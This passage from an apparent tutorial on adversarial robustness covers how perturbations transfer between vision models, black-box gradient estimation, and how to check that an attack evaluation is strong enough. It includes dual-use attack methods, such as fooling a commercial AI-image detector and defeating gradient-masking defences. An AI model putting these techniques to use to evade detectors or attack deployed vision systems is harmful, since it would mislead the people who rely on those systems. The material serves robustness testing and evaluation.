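A perturbation that works perfectly on its surrogate may have little effect on another model. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed perturbations on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on other ImageNet classifiers, including the transformers ViT and Swin. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified.

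| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Iterative FGSM, 10 steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| With momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| With momentum and variance tuning | 99.6 | 70.8 | 57.3 | 31.9 | 53.5 |

Iterative FGSM fooled the surrogate twice as often as FGSM but fooled every other model less often. The usual explanation is that it overfits to the surrogate, because each step follows the surrogate's gradient more closely, including details that other models don't share. Momentum smooths out some of these details by averaging over past steps. Variance tuning adds gradients from random points near the current image, so δ depends less on the gradient at any single point.

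As a simplified example, suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a part of length 1 that all models share and a part of length 3 that is unique to that model, with all these parts at right angles to each other. A small step along the surrogate's gradient then harms the target only 10% as much as a step of the same ℓ2 length along the target's own gradient.

An ensemble attack reduces this problem by maximising the average loss over M surrogates:

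(1/M) Σₘ Lₘ(x + δ, y).

Averaging the gradients of M surrogates keeps the shared part at length 1 but shrinks the rest to 3/√M. With nine surrogates, the step does 22% as much harm as a step along the target's gradient. Adding more surrogates can't raise this above 32%, because the target's own part remains unknown. Real gradients don't divide so cleanly into shared and separate parts, and models with similar designs share more than this example assumes, so diverse surrogates are more useful than near-copies.

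Eddoubi and colleagues used this average over seven detectors of AI-generated images to create the RAID dataset. Its perturbed images lowered the performance of every detector they tested outside the ensemble. They also fooled a commercial service, Sightengine, with noise computed on a single other detector. Sightengine rated one generated picture as fake with 70% confidence before they added the noise, and as real with 91% confidence afterward. They stress that passing on RAID doesn't show that a detector is robust, although failing shows that it isn't.

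### Which methods hold up under equal conditions

Researchers have proposed over a hundred transfer attacks, but have often compared them under unequal conditions. Many of these attacks transform the image before computing each gradient, so that δ has to work on slightly different versions of it. Averaging the gradient over more transformed copies makes any such attack stronger, but researchers often used several copies for a new method and only one for the older methods they said it outperformed.

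*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared all methods of this kind using the same number of copies for each. The earliest method, DI, did best. It resizes the image at random and pads it back to its original size. In one test with 20 copies, DI fooled the target on 76.5% of images, and VT, a newer method that adds random noise, fooled it on 68.6%. With one copy, DI fooled it on 65.4%.

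The next table gives some results from their larger comparison, which also used a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255. Most attacks took 50 steps, but the momentum attack took 10 because more steps could make it transfer less well. The columns show the percentage of images that each target model misclassified, followed by the mean LPIPS distance from the original images.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | Inception v3 | ViT | Adversarially trained model | LPIPS |
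|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 22.2 | 0 |
| PGD | 79.6 | 43.6 | 21.2 | 22.1 | 0.175 |
| Momentum | 85.7 | 55.8 | 31.4 | 22.6 | 0.290 |
| DI: random resizing | 99.0 | 69.8 | 36.9 | 22.9 | 0.176 |
| VT: random noise | 95.4 | 67.1 | 35.9 | 22.8 | 0.200 |
| Admix: blending in other images | 86.7 | 53.4 | 26.5 | 22.7 | 0.187 |
| FIA: disrupting important features | 97.5 | 88.4 | 61.8 | 25.1 | 0.225 |
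| RFA: adversarially trained surrogate | 77.7 | 81.1 | 73.3 | 62.0 | 0.226 |
| CDA: trained generator | 99.2 | 97.8 | 82.1 | 26.0 | 0.337 |

The row without an attack gives the baseline for the fifth column, where the adversarially trained model misclassified 22.2% of the unaltered images. PGD's success rate was 22.1%, so its perturbations had essentially no effect on this model. Only the attack whose surrogate was also adversarially trained raised the model's error rate much.

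Some of the advantage of momentum may come from larger perturbations. All the attacks had the same ℓ∞ budget, but PGD changes many pixels by less than the limit when their gradients keep changing sign. Judging from the image-quality scores that Zhao and colleagues report, the momentum attack's root-mean-square change was about 1.5 times PGD's. DI's changes were almost the same size as PGD's, so random resizing improves transfer without a larger perturbation. The strongest attack in the table, which used a network trained to generate perturbations, also made the most visible changes as measured by LPIPS.

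These results are for untargeted attacks. When Zhao and colleagues tried to make the target model give one chosen wrong answer, the momentum method succeeded on fewer than 3% of images, and the best of three related methods succeeded on 9.4%. PSPNet's response to Metzen and colleagues' street scene is consistent with these low success rates.

They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose architecture and training data they did not know. PGD changed the service's top label on 55% of images, and the strongest generator changed it on 94%. They tested only 100 images per attack. A changed label also isn't always an error, because two labels can both be right for the same photograph.

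### From a detector to a segmentation model

Perturbations can also transfer between models that perform different tasks. DAG's perturbations did so mainly when the detector and the segmentation model shared a backbone, VGG. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) attacked six object detectors and five instance segmentation models, all fine-tuned on the BDD100K driving dataset. They ran 40 steps of PGD at 16/255 on each model and tested the perturbed images on all eleven.

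The table gives the mAP of two segmentation models and one detector. R50 stands for a ResNet-50 backbone and Swin-T for a small transformer backbone.

| Perturbation computed on | Mask R-CNN, R50 | Mask2Former, Swin-T | Faster R-CNN, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 21.0 | 31.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, R50 (detector) | 1.5 | 9.4 | 17.0 |
| RetinaNet, R50 (detector) | 0.6 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T (detector) | 10.1 | 7.1 | 1.5 |
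| Mask R-CNN, R50 (segmentation) | 0.01 | 9.7 | 20.7 |
| Mask2Former, Swin-T (segmentation) | 13.4 | 2.8 | 22.4 |

Noise computed against a Faster R-CNN detector cut Mask R-CNN's mAP from 19.8 to 1.5. These two models share more than a backbone, since Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN by adding an outline for each object. But noise computed against RetinaNet, which has no proposal network, harmed Mask R-CNN even more. Among the models built on ResNet-50, the parts after the backbone therefore seem to matter little. Chen and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more.

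The two Swin-T models don't fit this conclusion well. Noise from the Swin-T detector left Mask2Former with an mAP of 7.1, barely lower than the 7.3 under noise from RetinaNet, which has a different backbone. Noise from Mask2Former harmed the Swin-T detector less than noise from Mask R-CNN did. Mask2Former may be a poor surrogate, since the attack was less effective even on Mask2Former itself. A shared backbone seems to help transfer a lot between ResNet models, but some transfer happens without one, and having one doesn't guarantee strong transfer. Nazeri and colleagues' results can't isolate the backbone's effect either, because their DETR variants share more than a backbone.

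Models with the same backbone often also start from the same pretrained weights. Separating the effect of the architecture from that of the weights would require training the same backbone from two different starting points. Instance segmentation and object detection both find individual objects, so these results may overstate how well perturbations transfer to less similar tasks.

Noise that harms both an object detector and a segmentation model rarely causes the same errors in both. Chen and colleagues use this to detect attacks by checking whether the two models report the same objects. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between one pair of models was 0.91 on unaltered images and about 0.1 when the attack targeted one of them. An attack designed to fool both models and make their answers agree raised agreement only to 0.52.

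### Why perturbations transfer at all

Goodfellow and colleagues also used their linear argument to explain transfer. If networks trained on the same task behave roughly like the same linear classifier, shifting an image in a direction that causes errors in one network should cause errors in the others. This fits the finding that a universal perturbation computed on one network also works on others. But it doesn't explain why separately trained networks rely on the same directions, especially ones that mean nothing to people.

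*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the same perturbation can fool different networks because of features in their training data. It defines a feature as useful if it predicts the correct label on ordinary images, and non-robust if a small perturbation can reverse what it predicts. On this account, training rewards any useful feature, including patterns that people don't notice or use. Different networks trained on similar data therefore learn many of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses those features fools them all.

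They tested this idea by relabelling adversarial examples:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a target class and compute a small perturbation that makes the classifier predict it.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class. A picture that still looks like a dog may now have the label "cat".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels only.
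5. Test the new network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled because the perturbations were small, with an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5, or about 2/255 per value if spread evenly. A network trained on it still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the target classes were random, compared with 95.3% for normal training. In a stricter version, every class had a fixed wrong target, so all dogs, for example, received the same wrong label. A network that relied on visible shapes would then get almost every test image wrong, but accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that helps to classify ordinary images.

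They also found that architectures which learned more from the relabelled images of a ResNet-50 were easier to fool with perturbations computed on that network.

In one of several replies published in the journal *Distill* in 2019, Gabriel Goh pointed out that perturbations may also contain traces of robust features, which could account for part of the accuracy with random targets. He found much less of this leakage with fixed targets, so the 43.7% accuracy with those targets, though lower, is the stronger evidence.

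Eric Wallace showed that a network can learn from wrong labels on unperturbed images. He trained networks on images that another model had misclassified, using that model's wrong answers as labels, and they did much better than chance on correctly labelled images. The wrong answers contain information about what the first model had learned. The relabelling experiment therefore looks like a case of one network learning from another, though non-robust features could still be part of what it learns.

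Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new network learned almost nothing useful about ordinary images. Some adversarial examples are therefore "bugs" of a single model. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had not claimed otherwise, and that their account is about perturbations that transfer. I think this narrower claim is well supported and compatible with the linear argument. It concerns what the shared directions are, while the linear argument explains why many tiny changes along them add up to a large effect.

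### Attacks without a surrogate

An attacker without a suitable surrogate can estimate the gradient from a model's scores. The simplest way is to change one pixel value by a small amount h in both directions and compare the losses:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + h at value i) − L(x − h at value i)] / 2h.

For the toy classifier's image (0.60, 0.40), changing the first pixel to 0.61 gives a loss of 0.6687, and changing it to 0.59 gives 0.7018. With h = 0.01, the estimated gradient for that pixel is about −1.65, the same as backpropagation gives.

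Estimating the gradient takes two queries for each colour value of each pixel, so one gradient for a 224 × 224 colour image takes 301,056 queries. A detector with a 640 × 640 input would need about 2.5 million queries, so a single step of PGD would take 34 hours at 20 images per second.

An attacker can save queries by changing all the values at once in a random direction u, measuring how quickly the loss changes along u, multiplying u by that rate, and averaging the results over many directions. The resulting estimate of the gradient is much less accurate. If the loss is roughly linear, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(q/(q + n)) for q directions and n pixel values. With 1,000 directions, or 2,000 queries, it is about 0.08 for the classifier and 0.03 for the detector. An ℓ2 step along the estimate would then raise the loss only 8% or 3% as much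 as one along the true gradient. The attacker can make up for this by taking more steps or by estimating the gradient on a coarser grid of pixels.

Detectors create a further problem because they usually return only the boxes that remain after thresholding and NMS. Many small changes to the image may barely change those boxes, and once a box drops out of the output, the attacker can no longer see its score. If the system returns only boxes and labels, a small change gives even less information, so attackers often use search methods that don't estimate a gradient. Square Attack, for example, changes random squares of the image and keeps each change that brings the model closer to an error.

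Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Out-of-the-box*, narrow the search to pixels that matter for a detection. They cover parts of the image to find a minimal set of pixels from which the detector still reports the object. In 62% of cases, part of this set lay outside the object's box. A single untuned change to only the pixels outside the box removed 3.3% of YOLO's detections, compared with 7.8% for pixels inside the box. For RT-DETR, a detection transformer, both rates were at most 0.1%.

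Restricting Square Attack to the important pixels reduced the share of values it changed from 98.7% to 7.2%, with a similar success rate. The attack doesn't necessarily take less computation overall, because finding those pixels also takes queries.

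## Checking that the search was strong enough

A perturbation that makes a model err proves that the model has a weakness, and anyone can confirm it by running the model on the changed image. A search that finds none proves much less, because it may have missed one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this as an asymmetry, because an attacker needs only one method that works while a defender has to show that no method can. Every measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a weak search can put that limit far above it.

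Random testing can miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that if a model fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

### Gradient masking

A model masks its gradients if an attack cannot use them to find harmful perturbations, even though such perturbations still exist. Defensive distillation did this by making the logits so large that the gradient usually rounded to zero.

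Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness to white-box attacks, and none offered a proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, which had three causes:

- *Missing or wrong gradients.* The defence includes an operation such as rounding, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere.
- *Random gradients.* The defence changes the image or the network at random on every run, so the gradient from one run may not apply to the next.
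- *Vanishing or exploding gradients.* The defence passes the image through a network many times in a row. If each of 50 passes halves the gradient, it ends up about 10¹⁵ times smaller.

They found a way around each problem. For missing gradients, they ran the defence normally on the forward pass but replaced the operation that blocked the gradient with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. Suppose the four-pixel classifier with the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ first rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. Its gradient is then zero, so PGD doesn't change the image. If the attacker computes the gradient as if rounding left each pixel unchanged, the result is (2, −1, 3, −2) again. Starting from an image with all pixels at 0.5, a sign step of 0.16 lowers x₁ and x₃ to 0.34 and raises x₂ and x₄ to 0.66. The defence rounds these to 0.3 and 0.7, and the score falls from 1.0 to −0.6. Using the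 approximation on the forward pass too worked much less well, or not at all, because the attack then optimises δ against a different model.

When gradients were random, they averaged them over many runs. Suppose the gradient at one pixel is 3 in half of all runs and −1 in the other half. Brightening the pixel raises the loss on average, but a single run gives the wrong sign half the time. The average of 30 runs gives the wrong sign about 0.3% of the time. When gradients vanished, they searched only among images that the repeated passes leave unchanged, so they no longer had to compute the gradient through those passes.

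These attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Without the adversarial training that some of the papers added, four defences had a robust accuracy of 0%, and two had 5% and 9%. The seventh kept 55%, although in theory an ideal attack would reduce it to 0%. The two defences that didn't mask their gradients both used adversarial training. One was the CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation size of about 8/255.

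### Warning signs in the results

Some results are impossible if the search works well, so a tester can often detect a weak attack without knowing what is wrong with it. The table shows invented accuracies, in per cent, for two models. Model A's results are plausible, but model B's show a warning sign in almost every row.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90 | 90 |
| Worst of many random perturbations, 8/255 | 89 | 71 |
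| FGSM, 8/255 | 58 | 62 |
| PGD, 20 steps, 8/255 | 49 | 75 |
| PGD, 200 steps, 8/255 | 48 | 66 |
| PGD, 20 steps, 16/255 | 22 | 76 |
| PGD, 200 steps, 128/255 | 0 | 35 |
| Square Attack (no gradients), 8/255 | 54 | 41 |

A random-noise control is a good place to start because it needs no gradient. A single random perturbation shows how much damage comes from the size of the change alone. On DETR-R50, random noise did little damage compared with optimised perturbations of the same size. Trying many random perturbations on each image also tests the gradient attack. Athalye and colleagues suggest at least 100,000 samples, none of which should fool the model on an image where the gradient attack failed. If one point in 10,000 within the budget causes an error, 100,000 samples will almost certainly include such a point. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) recommends starting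 with larger distances and reducing them each time the search succeeds. In the table, random noise does more harm to model B than 20 steps of PGD, so PGD isn't working.

The random-noise control tests the search, so it is useful whether or not a real attacker would use random noise. Some researchers skip it because they don't expect attackers to do so. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes how correcting one line of code broke a published defence called Sabre, and includes replies to criticism of Sabre's original evaluation. According to these replies, the evaluation left out random noise because its threat model covered only attacks that use gradients.

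Next, the tester raises the budget until accuracy reaches zero. At 128/255, an attack can turn every image into the same plain grey. The model then gives them all the same label, so its accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, can't exceed 10%. Model B's 35% shows that the attack did worse than this simple one. Accuracy should also never rise as the budget grows, but it did for ReACT-CLIP. A search can pass this test and still be weak at the budget of interest, as Croce and colleagues found with segmentation models.

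The number of steps and restarts should be high enough that increasing it barely changes the measured accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how many the attack needed to converge. Model B's accuracy falls by nine points between 20 and 200 steps, so 200 may not be enough either. Accuracy can also level off when the search is too weak. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), accuracy under 50-step PGD with 1,000 restarts levelled off but stayed above the accuracy under AutoAttack. Agreement between different attacks is better evidence of a strong search. In the same paper, three attacks with other losses gave accuracies of 51.19%, 51.26% and 51.47% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

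Iterative attacks should also beat one-step attacks. If FGSM does more damage than PGD, as it does for model B, PGD has probably got stuck, or its step size is wrong. Another explanation, given in the replies about Sabre, is that iterative attacks would do better if they perturbed only images that the model still classified correctly. If an attack keeps changing an image after fooling the model, the model may classify the image correctly again.

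Saving the best image an attack finds, instead of the last one, avoids missing earlier successes. If an attack fools the model at steps 6 to 9 but the model gives the right answer again at step 10, an implementation that returns only the last image reports a failure. For segmentation, the tester can keep the image with the fewest correctly classified pixels. If only the last image is kept, running an attack for longer can even raise the measured accuracy.

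Finally, the tester should run at least one attack that doesn't use gradients. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a black-box attack that outperforms the white-box ones is a sign of masked gradients. Square Attack reduces model B's accuracy to 41%, so the model's true robust accuracy is no higher than that, and all the PGD results at 8/255 are far too high.

Passing these checks is not enough for a new defence. Athalye and colleagues caution that the warning signs may not reveal every case of gradient masking, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* considers standard attacks with default settings insufficient, because the designers of those attacks tuned them against older defences. The tester should find out why the defence stops existing attacks and then design one that avoids the obstacle, which the paper calls an adaptive attack. In the evaluation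 of Sabre, the term meant choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, which is a useful but much weaker test.

### Faults in the code around the attack

An attack can also fail because of the code that prepares the images. Applying ε to rescaled pixel values, as described earlier, makes the budget several times too small. A related mistake makes an attack look stronger than it is. Suppose a model subtracts a mean of 0.45 from each pixel value and divides by 0.225, so that valid values range from −2 to 2.44. Clipping them to between 0 and 1 erases all detail in the darker and brighter parts of the image, and accuracy falls even without a perturbation.

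Two quick tests catch both mistakes. With ε = 0, the model's accuracy after the attack should equal its accuracy on the unaltered images. With ε = 8/255, the largest difference in pixel values between the original and final images should be 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

Resizing an image outside the computation that produces the gradient can weaken the perturbation before it reaches the model, which makes the model appear more robust than it is. Suppose an attacker computes δ for a small image, enlarges the result to the size of the original photograph, and submits it to a system that shrinks it again. If δ consists of vertical stripes that alternate between +8 and −8, doubling the size with bilinear interpolation and halving it by averaging leaves stripes of +4 and −4. A chequerboard of the same values is reduced to +2 and −2. To avoid this, the attacker can perturb the full-sized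 image and include the resizing step when computing the gradient.

Rounding matters most for very small budgets. Croce and colleagues attacked an ordinary UPerNet on Pascal VOC with an ℓ∞ budget of only 0.25/255, lowering its pixel accuracy from 93.4% to 70.0% and its mIoU from 77.2% to 36.9%. But an 8-bit image stores only whole steps of 1/255, so saving it removes any change of less than half a step. With this budget, a value of 100 can become at most 100.25, which is saved as 100, and the perturbation disappears. The result still shows how sensitive the model is to its numerical input, but nobody could carry out this attack by sending an ordinary 8-bit file.

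Rounding to the nearest whole number changes each value by at most half a step, which usually makes little difference with a budget of 8/255. Some programs drop the fraction instead. If an attack with a budget of 0.25/255 lowers a value from 100 to 99.75, these programs save it as 99, a change four times the budget. The safest procedure is to save the image, reload it, and then measure the size of the perturbation and the model's answer.

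### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced together with APGD, is the usual test for image classifiers. It makes several of these checks unnecessary by combining four different attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss
- APGD on a targeted version of the difference-of-logits ratio, aimed at several wrong classes in turn
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that uses linear estimates of the decision boundary and stays close to the original image
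- Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

Croce and colleagues explain that the black-box part is there mainly for defences that mask their gradients.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose a model classifies five images correctly before the attacks. The first version of APGD fools it on images 1 and 2, the targeted version on 1 and 3, FAB on 2 and 3, and Square Attack only on 4. Accuracy is 60% under each of the first three attacks alone and 80% under Square Attack alone, but only image 5 survives all four, so the robust accuracy is 20%. Adding an attack that is weak on average can therefore still lower the robust accuracy if it succeeds where the others fail, while adding near-copies of the same attack lowers it much less.

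The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. A shared test makes scores easier to compare, but each score is only an upper limit on the classifier's true robust accuracy. Scionis and colleagues showed that the ranking also depends on the budget.

AutoAttack is more reliable for adversarially trained models than for unusual defences. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, adding another strong attack to AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points. A defence that uses random choices or operations without gradients may still need an attack designed for it.

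### Comparing the attacks themselves

Two libraries may implement the same attack differently, so an attack's name doesn't guarantee its strength. In the 2025 version of *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, and some of them on four ImageNet models. They allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Their software wraps the model and records the best adversarial example found, even if the attack returns a different image.

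They compare attacks using an optimality score. For each image, they take the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found, and plot robust accuracy against the budget for this combined attack. Let ε₀ be the budget at which its curve reaches zero, and let ρ be the accuracy without an attack. The score of attack a is

(ρε₀ − area under a's curve) / (ρε₀ − area under the combined curve),

where both areas run from a budget of 0 to ε₀. The result is 1 if the attack always finds the smallest known perturbation and 0 if it finds nothing within ε₀.

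Suppose the smallest known perturbations for four correctly classified images are 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps of 1/255. Then ε₀ is 4 steps, and the area under the combined curve is the average perturbation, 2.5. One attack finds perturbations of 1, 3, 3 and 6 steps for the same images. The 6 counts as 4 because the curve stops at ε₀, so the attack's area is 2.75 and its score is (4 − 2.75) / (4 − 2.5), or 83%. The final ranking orders attacks by their average score over all tested models.

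The table shows the leading attacks. PDPGD is a minimum-norm attack that uses proximal steps, as ALMA prox does.

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Score (%) | Second on CIFAR-10 | Score (%) | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 98.4 | FMN | 85.3 | σ-zero |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93.2 | APGD | 90.9 | APGD |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 92.9 | APGD | 92.9 | DDN |
| ℓ∞ | APGD, targeted | 97.6 | APGD | 97.5 | APGD, targeted |

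APGD did well although it needs a fixed perturbation budget. Cinà and colleagues ran it at several budgets to find the smallest one that worked. None of the top-scoring attacks uses a fixed step size, but Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method from 2016 still scored 94.6% under ℓ∞. No attack reached 100%, so even the best one missed some smaller perturbations that others found.

The same attack scored very differently in different libraries. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) scored about 26%. ART's version uses five random starts by default instead of one, so it used up its 2,000 passes before trying smaller budgets. That makes it a poor choice under these conditions, but not necessarily incorrect. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original APGD scored 39.1%, while AdvLib's version scored 97%. The original used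 cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used the difference-of-logits ratio.

Cinà and colleagues also report five programming errors. For example, one implementation of DeepFool crashed if an image's label equalled the number of classes, and one version of FMN tried to access values outside the image. Such crashes are easy to notice, but an implementation that runs normally and returns weak results is more dangerous, because the tester may mistake the attack's failure for the model's robustness. The check with an unlimited budget exposes some of these cases, because every attack should then succeed on all images. ART's DeepFool succeeded on only 84.9% under ℓ2, and Foolbox's version of the Brendel and Bethge attack on 42.9% under ℓ∞.

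### Segmentation models that lost their robustness

Segmentation has no test as well established as AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues proposed the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), which runs APGD for 300 steps with each of three losses: masked cross-entropy, its class-balanced version and the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

For pixel accuracy, SEA keeps the most harmful of the three results for each image. This doesn't work for mIoU, because changing the result for one image affects class totals over the whole test set. SEA therefore starts with the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU. It then goes through the images in random order and switches to another attack's result whenever this lowers the mIoU. The mIoU usually stops falling after five to ten rounds. This method may not find the best combination, but it needs no further attacks on the model.

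On the robust UPerNet at 12/255, SEA reduced pixel accuracy to 28.1% and mIoU to 5.5%, both lower than with any of its losses alone. SEA includes no black-box attack, so it may overestimate the robustness of models that mask their gradients. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that masking is usually not a problem after adversarial training.

Some adversarially trained segmentation models turned out not to be robust at all. DDC-AT, for example, sorts pixels into groups during training and uses half ordinary and half adversarial images. Croce and colleagues reduced the pixel accuracy of a DDC-AT model to 0.2% with perturbations of size 2/255. Halmosi and Jelasity had already concluded that such models only obscure their gradients. Attacks on the network's internal features were crucial to exposing this weakness.

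*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) repeated the test on 22 supposedly robust models. It ran ten attacks on every image at 8/255 and kept the most harmful result. Eight of the attacks were four from an earlier version of SEA, ALMA prox, PDPGD, and DAG with two step sizes. The other two, which the paper added, run PGD with the Adam optimiser. One raises the cross-entropy, and the other lowers the cosine similarity between the logits and the correct labels.

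The next table shows their results for PSPNet on Cityscapes, in per cent. The second column gives the share of adversarial images in training.

| Training method | Adversarial images | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | mIoU, no attack | mIoU, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 93.09 | 0.00 | 66.28 | 0.00 |
| DDC-AT | 50 | 92.80 | 0.01 | 63.90 | 0.01 |
| PGD | 50 | 92.52 | 0.03 | 61.85 | 0.04 |
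| SegPGD | 50 | 91.77 | 0.01 | 59.71 | 0.01 |
| PGD | 100 | 83.83 | 51.45 | 32.74 | 16.37 |
| SegPGD | 100 | 83.32 | 69.84 | 31.19 | 20.29 |

All the models trained on an equal mix of ordinary and adversarial images collapsed under attack. Gu and colleagues had reported an mIoU of up to 23.1% under attack for models trained this way with SegPGD. Their models were not public, so Halmosi and colleagues trained new ones with the published code. The result doesn't directly prove that the original models would fail, but it makes the earlier scores hard to trust. The models trained only on adversarial images kept some robustness but lost about half their mIoU on ordinary images.

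The same model could appear far more robust under one attack than under another. The table below shows mIoU, in per cent, for DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes, calculated for each image and then averaged, instead of computed from totals for the whole test set.

| Attack | Ordinary | DDC-AT | SegPGD, 100% adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 49.6 | 32.7 |
| DAG, smaller steps | 5.5 | 45.3 | 32.8 |
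| Adam, cross-entropy | 1.4 | 1.1 | 23.1 |
| Adam, cosine similarity | 0.0 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Worst of all ten | 0.0 | 0.02 | 21.8 |

Someone who used only DAG would conclude that DDC-AT was the most robust of the three models, although it is almost as vulnerable as the ordinary model. Halmosi and colleagues also had to shrink DAG's perturbations to fit within 8/255, which may have weakened the attack further.

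### Small objects and background

Averaging mIoU over images also reveals a weakness in the more robust models. Suppose one image shows a bird of 10,000 pixels, another shows a bird of 100 pixels, and an attack erases only the small one. The usual method adds up the pixels from both images before computing the IoU, so the IoU for "bird" is 10,000/10,100, or 99%. Computing it separately for each image gives 100% and 0%, which average to 50%.

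Halmosi and colleagues found this pattern in the models trained by Croce and colleagues. Under attack, the larger of the two UPerNets they tested kept a pixel accuracy of 70.6% and a conventional mIoU of 32.7%. Its image-averaged mIoU, excluding the background, fell from 43.5% to 7.5%. Halmosi and colleagues suggest that the models learn to preserve accuracy on large objects at the expense of small ones, which is consistent with the predicted maps.

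Including background pixels in the accuracy can also hide failures. In the Pascal VOC validation set, 74% of pixels are background. A PSPNet trained only on PGD examples had 39.3% accuracy under attack across all pixels, but only 8.2% on pixels that belonged to objects.

### Are large benchmarks strong enough to rank models?

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) covers far more models than any of these studies, with 6,139 evaluations of 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors. The evaluations include natural corruptions as well as attacks. Each model's "reliability measure" is its lowest mIoU or mAP under the attacks. The segmentation attacks are PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD, and the detector attacks are PGD and Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method. Each attack takes 20 steps.

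An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 made almost all the segmentation models fail completely, so the results at that budget don't show which models are more robust. These failures are strong evidence of vulnerability, because a stronger attack could only lower the scores. Under ℓ2 attacks, models that did better on ordinary images also tended to be more robust. For detectors, the paper found at most a weak connection between performance on ordinary images and robustness.

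The paper argues that short, generic attacks are enough because it compares models with each other and doesn't need exact scores. That holds only if a stronger attack would lower the scores without changing the models' ranking, and the results for individual models give reason to doubt this. Under DAG, DDC-AT scored higher than a model that was far more robust under the full set of attacks. Among detectors, AlignDETR appeared more robust than DETR-R50 under standard AFOG but less robust under the vanishing version.

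The detector ranking is the less reliable of the two, because the basic iterative method is nearly the same attack as PGD, and neither uses a loss designed to make objects vanish or to fabricate them. The paper acknowledges that its attacks may miss weaknesses specific to detectors. I think the benchmark is good evidence that progress on ordinary images hasn't produced robust models, but it can't show which of two detectors with similar scores is more robust. A tester could check the order by running stronger and more varied attacks on a sample of the models.

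### Certified bounds

A certified bound avoids the problem of a weak search because it is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. For the four-pixel classifier, a perturbation of ℓ2 length r can lower the score by at most r√18, so an image with a score of 1.0 keeps its label for any r below 0.236. This is also the length of the smallest perturbation that an attack can find, so the bound is exact. For a deep network, the certified bound is usually smaller than the smallest perturbation an attack finds. Suppose the correct logit leads every other logit by 1.5, and a perturbation of length r can reduce this lead by at most 2r. No perturbation shorter than 0.75 can then change the label. If an attack finds an adversarial example at a length of 1.1, the smallest one lies somewhere between 0.75 and 1.1, and a stronger attack or a tighter proof can narrow this range.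 Neither a low certified bound nor a failed attack is therefore enough to judge how robust a model is. A proof also covers only the norm and the model it describes, so a certificate for small ℓ2 changes gives no guarantee against a large patch or a change in the image-processing code.
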